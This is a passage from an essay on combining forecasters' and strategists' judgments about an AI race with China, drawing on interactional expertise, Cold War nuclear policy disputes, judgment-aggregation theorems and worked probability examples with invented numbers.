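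Smith also argues that outsiders bring new ideas. In a study he cites, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear, and each group had more original ideas for the other two fields than for its own. This is a good reason to let outsiders make proposals but a weaker one to let them judge, because many original ideas are bad. Several of the outsiders he admires also worked in fields where mistakes were soon discovered. Nate Silver could move from baseball statistics to election forecasting and prove himself there because elections keep happening, but an outsider with a new theory of nuclear escalation has no similar way to test it.

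In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley accept that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have thought. But they think a trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking a field's opinions and the state of its debates very seriously and being cautious about dissent. People learn this through long experience in a field, so trespassers almost always lack it. A newcomer to deterrence theory might build a proposal on a clever paper without knowing that specialists had found a serious flaw in it years before.

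### Learning to talk with the other side

From the mid-1990s, the sociologist Harry Collins spent about ten years going to the conferences and workshops of physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their equipment, but he found he could discuss physics competently with them. He called this interactional expertise, as opposed to the contributory expertise of people who do the work themselves.

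In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) explain interactional expertise by separating language from practice. A community needs both to develop its understanding of the world, but they claim that an individual can acquire that understanding from the language alone, through long immersion in conversation with practitioners. They worry that people will use the term to license anyone who claims to have such expertise. A strategist who says "compute" and "scaling" at conferences may only have learned the vocabulary.

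*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests of Collins's own expertise. In the first, he and a physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to tell them apart. Seven couldn't, and two thought Collins was the physicist. In the second, in 2015, he and three other groups answered eight new questions. Markers gave each answer up to four points, for a maximum of 32.

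| Who answered | Score from gravitational-wave physicists | Score from ordinary social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

No group had more than four people, and Collins organised the test himself. Still, an outsider who had spent years on the subject did almost as well as the specialists, while scientists from the same department did little better than the sociologists.

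In the right-hand column, markers who didn't know the subject gave everyone about the same score, which is bad news for the aide. Neil Levy reaches a similar conclusion by argument in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. A layperson might distrust an expert because of his financial interests, but she usually can't tell whether a rival expert's interests are any less compromising. Levy thinks grading experts this way is itself close to trespassing. The aide can't avoid it completely, since she has to advise on the bill. But she can ask someone with interactional expertise in the relevant field what its members think of a speaker, instead of relying on who sounds convincing to her.

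Interactional expertise fades without regular contact. By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year. He thought the physicists were wrong on a question about underground detectors, but he was relying on an explanation they had dropped during the previous decade. AI changes much faster, so a strategist who learned the subject from the models of 2023 could already be out of date.

Collins found it even harder to keep track of whom to take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that claimed to link gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. It looked respectable, but Collins asked around and found that only he had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility with other physicists. An outsider could have studied the paper for months without learning this. Levy and Varley have this kind of know-how in mind.

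### Arguments that nobody can check

The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015) that fields have become so specialised that each has its own standards for what counts as a good argument, and outsiders can't apply them. So someone fluent in two fields still can't check all of an argument that also depends on several others, and there may be nobody who can.

Having a specialist check each step doesn't fully solve this problem, because mistakes can occur between steps. Suppose a forecaster reports that China is six months behind the United States, meaning that its best models reach the same test scores six months later. A strategist takes this to mean that China's armed forces are six months behind in using AI, and works out how Beijing would react. A machine-learning researcher would approve the forecast and a China specialist would approve the analysis of Beijing's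 reaction, but neither would notice that the strategist had used "behind" in a different sense. People with interactional expertise are most useful here, since they can ask the forecaster and the strategist what each meant.

Millgram's worry is less serious when results can be tested. No single physicist could verify every part of a gravitational-wave detector, but in 2015 the detectors picked up a signal. A strategy for deterring a rival's AI project is harder to test, because it might appear to work for years before a single disastrous failure.

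### Physicists and the test ban

Scientists and strategists had already argued over this question during the Cold War. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on nuclear tests, which would be worth little if a country could cheat undetected. The physicist Albert Latter then showed that a country could muffle a small underground explosion by setting it off in a very large hole. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962), by the Air Force historian Herman Wolk, reports that scientists unanimously accepted his finding.

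They agreed about the hole but still disagreed about the treaty. Hans Bethe, who had taken part in the talks, wrote in August 1960 that he believed the Soviets were sincere and did not intend to cheat. Edward Teller thought that a complete ban "could be neither policed nor enforced" and would leave American security dependent on Soviet honesty. Both were eminent physicists, but Wolk concludes that their positions rested on political judgments about whether to trust Moscow, and that scientists have no special insight into such questions. Wolk worked at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and missiles, so he had a professional reason to share Teller's suspicions. But his point counts against Teller's political judgment as much as Bethe's.

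About a year after Bethe's article, the Soviet Union broke the voluntary moratorium on testing. This embarrassed Bethe, but it doesn't show that Moscow would have cheated on a treaty with inspections. The treaty the three governments signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them fairly easily, but not underground. The physics of detection limited what the negotiators could agree on, but it didn't settle whether a limited ban was worth having.

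The political scientist Robert Gilpin studied these quarrels in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962). He traced scientists' disagreements over weapons largely to their political beliefs about the Soviet Union and the arms race, and grouped them into schools by those beliefs. He also criticised the American government for treating the 1958 conference of experts in Geneva as purely technical. The governments had asked the experts whether a monitoring system could detect violations of a test ban. Scientists can estimate what share of secret tests such a system would catch, but how large a share is enough depends on how much damage one undetected test would do and how tempted the other side is to test in secret.

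Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, went further in "Scientists, Seers and Strategy" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1963), where he denied that physicists had any special authority on strategic questions. Knowing how a bomb works is little help in working out how to base a bomber force, what it will cost to protect, or how an opponent will respond. In a passage from the same year, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), he also advised extreme scepticism towards sweeping predictions that come with a demand for urgent and sweeping action. A good example is the physicist Leo Szilard's prediction the year before that the world had only a slim chance of getting through the next ten years without war.

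But Wohlstetter's own expertise is open to question. He had trained in mathematical logic, and Herman Kahn, another founder of the field, had trained as a physicist. They and a few colleagues had largely created the kind of analysis in which they were now the authorities. Philip Green, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, remarked that academics, not military planners, had written the literature on nuclear strategy, and he thought that some of its short-run calculations rationalised decisions that were plainly irrational in the long run. Paul Warnke, who ran President Carter's arms control agency, said he had never met a general or admiral who really agreed with Wohlstetter's ideas about fighting with nuclear weapons. Smith might call this squatting, but a kinder description is that the questions were new and hybridized, so everyone who tried to answer them was trespassing on someone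 else's field.

### The missile-defence inquiry

In 1969 the Nixon administration proposed Safeguard, a system of interceptors to protect America's Minuteman missile silos. Wohlstetter supported it in testimony to the Senate. Its opponents included three scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: George Rathjens, Steven Weinberg and Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser.

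Part of the dispute was over how many of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet surprise attack in the mid-1970s if nobody defended them. Rathjens estimated about a quarter and Wohlstetter about 5%. A gap that size can come from quite modest differences in the assumptions. In the simplest version of the calculation, if the attacker aims *n* warheads at each silo and each warhead has a chance *k* of destroying it, then

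share of missiles that survive = (1 − *k*)ⁿ

If the attacker aims one warhead at each silo, and each warhead has a 75% chance of destroying its silo, 25% of the missiles survive. If the attacker adds a second warhead for each silo, or raises the chance to 95%, only about 5 or 6% survive. The share that survives therefore depends on the accuracy and power of Soviet warheads, how much blast a silo can withstand, and whether the attacker can replace missiles that fail on launch.

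Neither estimate could show whether the United States needed Safeguard. Even if only 5% of the missiles survived, 50 would be left, and the country also had bombers and 41 missile submarines. Opponents thought no Soviet leader would attack while these forces could strike back, whereas supporters didn't want to depend on them alone. It was also unclear whether Safeguard would work, since its radars were vulnerable and the Soviets could overwhelm it by building more warheads. If 90% of the missiles had been likely to survive undefended, there would have been little reason to protect them, so the calculation could have ended the argument. With estimates of 5% and 25%, senators still had to decide what Soviet leaders might risk, and they let the programme go ahead by a single vote.

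Wohlstetter then complained to the Operations Research Society of America, a professional body for people who use mathematics to analyse military and business operations, about how his opponents had argued. The society appointed a committee, which reported in September 1971. It largely upheld Wohlstetter on the survival of the Minuteman force and found much of his opponents' analysis misleading or mistaken. It also set out guidelines for how analysts should behave in public debates.

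Rathjens, Weinberg and Wiesner had refused to take part. They denied that the society had any right to judge them, and objected that it had concentrated on one narrow calculation and neglected the larger question of whether Safeguard made sense. Some of the society's members were also unhappy to see it police a political debate. The best reason for such an inquiry, which DiPaolo gives, is that senators couldn't check the calculations and had to trust the people who did them. But the critics had a point about its scope, because the committee was competent to say who had calculated correctly, and readers could easily take its verdict on the calculation for a verdict on Safeguard.

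Both sides had trouble recognizing which of their premises belonged to the other's field. The scientists' most important premise, that the submarines would deter Moscow whatever happened to Minuteman, was a judgment about Soviet leaders, on which their knowledge of missiles gave them no special authority. Wohlstetter had insisted that strategy was separate from physics, yet his case for Safeguard started from the strength of concrete and the accuracy of warheads. If the committee was right, he handled that technical material better than the scientists did, probably because he had spent years calculating how forces survive attacks. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* suggests that jurors can often spot a trespasser from his credentials and track record. A senator who went by credentials alone would have taken the missile calculation to the scientists rather than to Wohlstetter,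 who had the stronger track record in such calculations.

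## How can answers from two kinds of expert be combined?

Suppose the legislator's aide has found forecasters and strategists who keep to their own fields. She wants to know how likely China is to attack an American AI project. That is a mixed question, so she has to combine their answers. The obvious methods are voting and averaging, and both can give a wrong answer even when every expert has reasoned carefully.

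The problem with voting is familiar from courts. In an example from *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. She is liable only if there was a valid contract and she broke it. Suppose the judges vote like this:

| | Valid contract? | Did she break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
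| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. According to *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021), it is unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. But a panel on AI could easily run into it. Most members might think takeoff will be fast, and most might think a fast takeoff would provoke an attack, while only a minority hold both views and so expect an attack.

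Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't help much. *Group knowledge and group rationality* (List 2005) explains a theorem that List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002. When propositions are linked, as in the contract case, no rule can accept any combination of consistent opinions, count everyone's opinion equally, treat every proposition the same way and always give a complete and consistent set of answers. A panel has to give up at least one of these requirements, and List thinks a panel of specialists may do well to give up both equal votes and equal treatment of propositions.

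### Dividing the premises among specialists

In List's version, the panel splits into subgroups, and each votes only on the premise it specialises in. The panel then derives the conclusion from those votes, without voting on it separately.

Voting on the premises has a large advantage over voting on the conclusion. Suppose each member has a 65% chance of judging any one premise correctly, and a conclusion is true only if two premises are. When the conclusion is true, a member will get both premises right, and so recognise that it is true, only 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65). Since most members will then be wrong about the conclusion, adding members makes a direct vote on it more likely to miss the truth, whereas adding members makes a vote on each premise more likely to be right. This assumes that members make their mistakes independently.

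Splitting the panel also has a drawback, because fewer people vote on each premise. List calculates how much more accurate the specialists have to be to make up for this. In a panel of 50 with two premises, members who would be right 60% of the time as generalists need to be right about 64% of the time as specialists. The required improvement is small here, but it grows with the number of subgroups. In a panel of 52 with four premises, members who would be right 75% of the time as generalists need to reach 91% as specialists.

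The aide can't be sure of even the small improvement. The experts in Tetlock's long study did no better in their own fields than outside them. If that were true of China specialists, restricting them to questions about China would lose their votes on other questions without making the answers more accurate. The case for dividing the work is stronger on questions where specialists demonstrably know more, such as how a Chinese ministry operates or whether test answers have leaked into a model's training data.

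The choice of premises can also determine the result. List describes three experts who disagree about whether a city's air pollution exceeds a certain level, whether pollution above that level makes people ill, and whether residents are at greater risk. If the panel votes on the pollution level and the medical link, it concludes that residents are at greater risk. If it votes on the pollution level and the risk, it concludes that the medical link doesn't exist. The experts hold the same opinions in both cases. An official who wanted a particular verdict on AI could therefore get it by drafting the questions, so the aide should check who chose the premises as well as who voted on them.

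### When specialists overrule everyone

Giving specialists the final say can also commit a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, illustrate this with a committee on climate change. Half of its members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a critical threshold, and they say that emissions do. The other half are experts on whether emissions above the threshold would cause global warming, and they say that such emissions would. If the committee defers to both groups of experts, it should conclude that there will be global warming. But each half disagrees with the other half's expert judgment, so every member rejects that conclusion.

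The same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 90% chance but thinks it would lead to an attack only 10% of the time. A strategist gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance but thinks it would lead to an attack 90% of the time. Both see no chance of an attack without a fast takeoff, so both put the overall chance of an attack at 9%. If the aide relies on each expert only in his own field, she takes the forecaster's 90% for a fast takeoff and the strategist's 90% for an attack following one, and gets 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

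If each expert really is much better in his own field, 81% is the right answer, though it would be odd to tell a legislator that an attack is likely when both of her experts think it very unlikely. Each expert's 9% relies on an amateur's guess about the other field, so their agreement is a coincidence. If she doubts that they are much better in their own fields, the fact that both expect no attack deserves more weight. Dietrich and List say that which method gets closer to the truth depends on how competent people are on each question and whether their errors are independent. Before reporting 81%, the aide should at least show each expert the other's number and ask for his reasons.

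Dietrich and List prove that the conflict is general. If the propositions are sufficiently connected, no consistent rule can accept every combination of opinions, give two people or subgroups the final say on different propositions, and also respect unanimous judgments. Members can avoid the conflict by deferring to each other's expertise before they vote on anything else. It is enough for one member to defer on every question that belongs to someone else. Her opinions then include all the specialists' answers and are consistent, so she can't join a unanimous vote that contradicts those answers.

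### The formula

The aide can get much the same effect by asking the strategist to suppose that the forecaster's scenario has come true. She first needs a list of scenarios for AI progress that don't overlap and that together cover every possibility. The chance of an attack is then

P(attack) = the sum, over all scenarios, of P(scenario) × P(attack, given that scenario)

Forecasters supply the first term, the probability of each scenario, and strategists supply the second, the probability of an attack if that scenario occurs. The formula is a basic rule of probability, so any dispute must be about the numbers put into it.

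In the following example all the numbers are invented. "Plateau" means that AI stops well short of superintelligence.

| Scenario | Forecaster: chance of scenario | Forecaster: chance of attack in it | Strategist: chance of scenario | Strategist: chance of attack in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Plateau | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
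| Total chance of attack | | 0.51 | | 0.066 |

The forecaster's total is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.51. The strategist's is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.066. If the aide had asked each only for a total, she would probably have averaged the two and got 0.288.

If she divides the questions instead, she combines the forecaster's chances for the scenarios with the strategist's chances of an attack:

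0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.181

The average is more than 50% larger than the divided answer because it includes opinions that the divided answer leaves out. It gives equal weight to the forecaster's total, which depends on his belief that Beijing would attack in 60% of slow takeoffs, and the strategist's total, which depends on his belief that AI will probably stall. If both beliefs are wrong, the errors push the average in opposite directions, but they won't necessarily cancel out.

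The average is even higher than the 0.256 the aide would get by giving each question to the wrong expert, with the strategist judging AI and the forecaster judging Beijing. This is because the forecaster is more alarmed than the strategist on both subjects. He multiplies a high chance of takeoff by a high chance of attack, and his result is so large that it dominates the average.

The aide can give each expert some weight in the other's field. A forecaster may know something about how Chinese laboratories see American progress, and a strategist may have good reasons to doubt a company's claims. If she gives each expert 80% of the weight in his own field and 20% in the other's, the chances of the three scenarios are 0.164, 0.456 and 0.38, and the chances of an attack in each are 0.58, 0.24 and 0.036. The overall chance of an attack is then about 0.218.

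### Which disagreement matters most

The table contains several disagreements, and the aide doesn't have time to investigate them all. To find the important ones, she can start from the divided answer, replace one expert's number with the other's, and see how much the total changes.

| Change to the divided answer | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.181 |
| Use the forecaster's chance of attack in a slow takeoff (0.60, not 0.15) | 0.406 |
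| Use the forecaster's chance of attack in a fast takeoff (0.90, not 0.50) | 0.261 |
| Use the forecaster's chance of attack in a plateau (0.10, not 0.02) | 0.205 |
| Use the strategist's chances for all three scenarios | 0.066 |

Replacing the estimate of what Beijing would do in a slow takeoff changes the total chance of attack the most, raising it by more than 22 percentage points. Replacing all three scenario probabilities lowers it by about half as much, even though the experts differ tenfold on the chance of a fast takeoff, the scenario that gets most of the attention. Changing the chance of attack in a scenario moves the total by that change multiplied by the chance of the scenario. The slow-takeoff estimate has a large effect because the forecaster considers that scenario the likeliest and the two experts are 45 points apart on the chance of attack in it.

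Given these numbers, the aide should spend her next week asking other China specialists about a takeoff that lasts years. She should also ask the forecaster why he said 0.6. He may be judging a question outside his expertise, or he may be picturing something much more dramatic than the strategist is, such as American systems that can already break into Chinese military networks halfway through a slow takeoff.

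If both experts had instead said that Beijing would attack in 90% of fast takeoffs and almost never otherwise, they could disagree only about how likely a fast takeoff is. In that case, she should spend the week with forecasters.

### Why the weights can't vary by topic

Skipping the scenarios and giving each group more say over the events closest to its subject can produce incoherent probabilities. Suppose strategists set the chance of an attack at 0.1, because attacks are their subject, and forecasters set the chance of both a fast takeoff and an attack at 0.75, because takeoff is theirs. An attack during a fast takeoff is still an attack, so it can't be more likely than an attack of any kind. With these numbers, the chance of an attack without a fast takeoff would have to be −0.65.

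Less extreme numbers can also conflict. In the worked example, the forecaster puts the chance of a fast takeoff with an attack at 0.18, which is higher than the strategist's 0.066 for any attack, with or without a fast takeoff.

János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved results that explain the difficulty. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, summarise and extend them. Suppose a group wants a combined probability for every event on a list, and that the list also includes every event it can build from the others with "and", "or" and "not". The group imposes two requirements:

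1. The combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the experts give to that event.
2. If every expert is certain of something, the group is certain of it too.

Unless the list is trivially short, the only method that meets both requirements is a weighted average in which each expert has the same weight on every event. A forecaster with 70% of the weight on takeoff must also have 70% on what Beijing will do, so the method can't give experts more weight on the subjects they know best.

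The formula avoids this by breaking the first requirement. The aide doesn't ask anyone for the chance of a fast takeoff with an attack, but calculates it from the forecaster's chance of a fast takeoff and the strategist's chance of an attack if one happens. The results will be coherent whatever numbers between 0 and 1 they give, as long as the chances of the scenarios add up to 1.

Dropping the first requirement is reasonable for combined events anyway. Dietrich and List point out that it would be implausible to work out the chance of "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase" while ignoring what the experts think about each one separately. Asking about every combination would also be impractical, because five logically independent events produce more than four billion of them.

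The companion paper, *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017), studies groups that combine opinions on a few basic premises first and derive the rest. If the group must preserve every certainty its members share, including certainties about combinations of premises, then for most sets of premises it again has to use the same rule for every premise. If it preserves agreement only on the premises themselves, the rule can differ from one premise to another unless the premises are very tightly connected. So if an aide gives forecasters and strategists different weights on different premises, her conclusion may contradict something they all believed, as the 81% did.

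Simple averages can also make unrelated events look related, which she could easily miss. Suppose two experts agree that a fast takeoff and a Chinese economic crisis are unrelated. One gives each event a 90% chance and the other gives each a 10% chance. The average for each event is 50%, so if the events are unrelated, the chance of both should be 25%. But averaging the experts' figures for both events happening, 81% and 1%, gives 41%. These averages imply that the events are strongly related, which neither expert believes.

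The result also depends on whether the estimates are averaged before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts put the chance that Beijing is racing at 10% and 50%, and then a report comes in that is nine times as likely if Beijing is racing as if it isn't. If each expert updates first, they reach 50% and 90%, which average 70%. If the aide first averages the original estimates to get 30% and then updates that herself, she gets about 79%.

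### What each panel hands over

Statisticians have built systems that divide questions among experts in other fields. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (Smith, Barons and Leonelli, 2015) discusses two of them, one for nuclear emergencies and one for food poverty in Britain. Governments' conflicting responses to the 1986 Chernobyl accident had confused the public, so European institutes built a shared system called RODOS. One part estimated how much radioactive material a plant might release, others where the wind would carry it, and others the effects on people, animals and crops.

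Different groups of scientists had built the parts, and nobody had a good formula for combining their uncertainties. Each part therefore passed only its average prediction to the next. Smith and colleagues warn that this can be very misleading.

Handing over only an average could badly mislead the aide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks a takeoff is equally likely to last two months or 22 months, which averages to a year. The strategist gives an attack a 5% chance in either case because, as in the dispute over MAIM, Beijing might have no time to react to a two-month takeoff and no need to panic about a 22-month one. But he gives it a 60% chance if the takeoff lasts a year, when Beijing would have both the time and the motive. If the aide gets only the forecaster's average, the aide will report 60%, although the two experts' views together imply 5%.

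But experts don't always have to hand over every detail. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017) explains that the final calculation often depends on only a few summaries of each panel's work, which the panel can produce quickly. In the takeoff example, if the forecaster had given a measure of the spread as well as the average, the aide would have known that a year was the one length the forecaster didn't expect.

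Analysing the food system means combining the work of sociologists, doctors, supply-chain experts and crop scientists. Smith and colleagues worry about panels using different estimates of the same thing. The price of oil, for example, affects how much food farmers grow, how much it costs to transport and how much money households have left to spend on it. If each panel assumes a different price, their combined answer describes a situation that couldn't occur. Forecasters and strategists also share assumptions. If the forecaster thinks the United States is seven months ahead, and the strategist is judging how Beijing would react to a two-year lead, multiplying their numbers gives a meaningless result. The aide should write down the shared assumptions and have both groups use them.

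Keeping the panels separate also has conditions, and *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) names two of them. Each panel's uncertainties should be unrelated to the others', and new evidence should divide into parts that each concern only one panel. Each panel can then update its own numbers without anyone rebuilding the whole system, so a crop scientist with new data on wheat doesn't have to consult the doctors.

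Evidence about AI often fails the second condition. Satellite images of China building an enormous new datacentre, for example, would be evidence both about how fast Chinese AI will improve and about what Beijing intends. If the forecaster and the strategist each update on the images alone, they may rely on explanations that can't both be true. The forecaster might assume the datacentre is for an attempt at superintelligence, while the strategist assumes it is for a cloud service. They need to discuss such evidence together.

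RODOS also presented its results so that officials could weigh the strategies against each other. In one output, the most drastic strategy relocated 706,000 people, averted an estimated 3,200 fatal cancers and cost 28 billion roubles, while the mildest relocated 3,000 people, averted 380 cancers and cost 14 billion. Smith and colleagues cite research which found that decision-makers reject even accurate suggestions from a system if it gives no reasons for them. The aide should therefore show the legislator all six numbers behind the 18% and name the person who supplied each.

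### Scenarios that a strategist can use

A strategist can't say much about Beijing's reaction to "a fast takeoff" unless he knows what one would look like from Beijing. He will fill in the missing details himself, often with guesses about technology. Suppose he says 0.5 because he thinks China would attack in 80% of the fast takeoffs it noticed and in 5% of those it didn't, and he assumes that it would notice 60% of them:

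0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5

Now suppose security engineers think China would notice only 20% of fast takeoffs. The chance of an attack in a fast takeoff falls to 0.2, and the total in the worked example falls from 0.181 to 0.121. The strategist's opinion of Beijing hasn't changed, but his estimate relied on a technical assumption that nobody had asked him about.

The aide can avoid this by describing each scenario by the details that matter to a government: which country leads and by how long, how long the takeoff lasts, what the systems can do at each stage, and what outsiders can see. She can also ask the strategist what else he assumed. But she should limit the number of scenarios, since four details with three options each already make 81, too many for a strategist to answer thoughtfully.

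Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), at the Centre for Future Generations, worked with experts to identify the main parameters of AI's development and built five scenarios from them. Such scenarios are much easier to question than the single word "fast". But these five are meant to clarify assumptions, not to supply probabilities, and they include geopolitical competition alongside a plateau and a rapid takeoff. Including competition makes sense for planning, but it would create two problems in the formula. A forecaster would have to judge how likely states are to compete, which is a strategic question, and the strategist would be conditioning on part of the behaviour he was supposed to predict.

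Strategists may also find it hard to suppose something they don't believe. A strategist who gives a fast takeoff a 2% chance may picture only a mild version of it, in which Beijing has little to fear. The forecaster has the same difficulty with the plateau. The aide can ask each of them to describe the scenario in a paragraph before giving a number, and check whether the other recognises it as the same scenario.

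### Errors that both groups share

Dividing the questions between forecasters and strategists doesn't help when both groups are wrong for the same reason. If AI companies exaggerate how quickly their models are improving, forecasters may overestimate the chance of a fast takeoff, and strategists who read the same announcements may overestimate how alarmed Beijing will be. If each estimate is 1.5 times the correct value, their product will be 2.25 times the correct value.

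The formula also hides connections between the two groups' uncertainties. Suppose the aide can't tell whether the chance of a fast takeoff is 0.1 or 0.3, or whether the chance of an attack in one is 0.3 or 0.7, and considers the values in each pair equally likely. If the two uncertainties are unrelated, she can multiply the averages, 0.2 and 0.5, and get 0.10. But both numbers might depend on how powerful advanced AI turns out to be. More powerful systems would speed up research more and frighten Beijing more. If the two numbers are always high together or low together, the chance is 0.12:

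½ × (0.3 × 0.7) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.12

The difference is small here, but it grows with the uncertainties. The aide can reduce it by telling the strategist, as part of the scenario, how powerful the systems are.

Shared errors are harder to find than disagreements because nobody argues about them. Forecasters and strategists might all assume that the attacker would be China, or that the target would be in the United States. The formula would then leave out an American attack on a Chinese project, but the resulting number would look just as precise. A critic from outside both groups may be more likely to notice the omission than another forecaster or strategist.

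### When policy changes the technology

Governments can speed up AI development, slow it down or stop it by force, but the formula treats it as something that happens first and that governments then react to. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by some date has to assume something about what governments will do, and may not realise what he has assumed.

The AI Futures Project's published materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns caused by politics. But its members hadn't thought much about such slowdowns, and some were explicitly assuming that none would occur. In its August 2026 update, the group decided to forecast what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. It considers this more informative than a forecast that includes guesses about how much governments might slow it down.

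The aide should define each scenario by how AI would develop if no government interfered, then ask the strategist how likely an attack would be if AI were on that course. This leaves the political guess to the strategist, who is better placed to make it. It also keeps successful attacks, which matter most, in the scenario that provoked them. Suppose China sabotages an American project on the verge of a fast takeoff, and the takeoff never happens. If "fast takeoff" means one that actually occurs, this attack would count under "slow takeoff" or "plateau" instead.

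To compare policies, she needs a separate calculation for each:

P(attack, given a policy) = the sum, over all scenarios, of P(scenario, given the policy) × P(attack, given the scenario and the policy)

Here the scenarios are the courses AI would take under the policy if nobody attacked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agreement to slow down changes the forecaster's chances to 0.05 for a fast takeoff, 0.45 for a slow one and 0.5 for a plateau. If the strategist's numbers stay the same, the chance of an attack falls from 0.181 to about 0.103. But the strategist might point out that a fast takeoff under an agreement would mean someone had cheated, which would make an attack more likely. If he raises his chance for that scenario from 0.5 to 0.8, the overall chance of an attack is about 0.118, which is still lower than without the agreement, but by less than if only the forecaster's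 numbers had changed.

The AI Futures Project's model now simulates the training of the leading AI system, so forecasters can more easily predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. They can't use it to predict whether any government will adopt such a policy. A slowdown deal could change the speed of takeoff as well as its date. If the deal collapsed after countries had spent years accumulating chips, takeoff could be faster than if they had never signed it.

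AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* shows how much can depend on governments. In it, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox report in an Effective Altruism Forum post that the scenario's authors give something like this plan a 5–20% chance of happening.

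That 5–20% is a forecast about governments by people who mostly forecast technology, and an overall forecast depends heavily on it. Suppose the chance of superintelligence by 2032 is 60% without such a plan and 2% with one. The overall figure is then about 57% if the plan has a 5% chance and about 48% if it has a 20% chance. A strategist who gave the plan a 50% chance would get 31%. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore still differ by 26 points on the chance of superintelligence by 2032.

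### Does breaking up a question improve the answer?

The arithmetic behind the formula is certain, but people might still be worse at judging the parts than the whole. Psychologists have tested this mostly with quantities. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported experiments in which people estimated quantities either directly or by estimating several components and multiplying them. Breaking the problem up improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise it often made the estimates worse.

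This result is mildly encouraging, because people are very unsure of the chance that China attacks an American datacentre. But it concerns quantities that someone could look up afterwards. The same people also estimated all the components, so it doesn't directly test whether a forecaster and a strategist do better by dividing a question between them. List's results are about that kind of division, but they are mathematical and depend on his assumptions about how good the specialists are.

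Some ways of dividing a question clearly make estimates worse. When Tetlock had experts consider the many routes by which Canada might or might not break up, their probabilities added up to far more than 100%. The formula prevents part of this error by requiring the scenario probabilities to add up to 100%. It doesn't constrain the chance of an attack in each scenario, so a strategist who has just read three vivid scenarios could still overestimate that chance in all of them.

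A long chain of premises tends to cause the opposite error. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't show that 2% was wrong, but the method could mislead. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

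A chain can push the answer too low in two other ways. People may be reluctant to give any step a number close to 100%. If someone should say 95% for each of five steps but says 85%, the answer falls from 77% to 44%. A chain also leaves out other routes to the outcome, as Delaney's three-step estimate for sabotage did.

These are good reasons to keep chains short and to state every step as a conditional, but a low probability at the end of a chain can still be right. A plan that really needs ten separate things to go right is usually a bad bet, and people tend to underestimate how quickly the risks add up. If ten steps each have a true 90% chance of success, all ten succeed only 35% of the time.

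The formula needs only two numbers for each scenario, which limits the error, though each number may itself depend on a chain of estimates. The aide can test for both kinds of error by asking a few experts for the overall chance of an attack before showing them the scenarios. If they say 5% and the formula gives 18%, they should look for the scenario that accounts for most of the difference. They may find that they had never considered a slow takeoff, or that the strategist's 15% for it was too high.

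## Can a strategy be chosen while the experts still disagree?

The aide's experts may still disagree about the numbers when the legislator has to vote. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president and former Pentagon official, says that technologists are "a little out of their depth" on national security and that many security specialists haven't kept up with AI. He therefore wants a strategy that doesn't focus on one problem at the expense of the others. A government crash programme to build AGI would suit a country that cared only about its lead, but it might spur China to race. A moratorium might prevent a rogue AI but let China get ahead.

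Other researchers have looked for policies that make sense whichever experts turn out to be right. Each proposal avoids some of the disputed premises but still depends on others.

### Eight possible worlds

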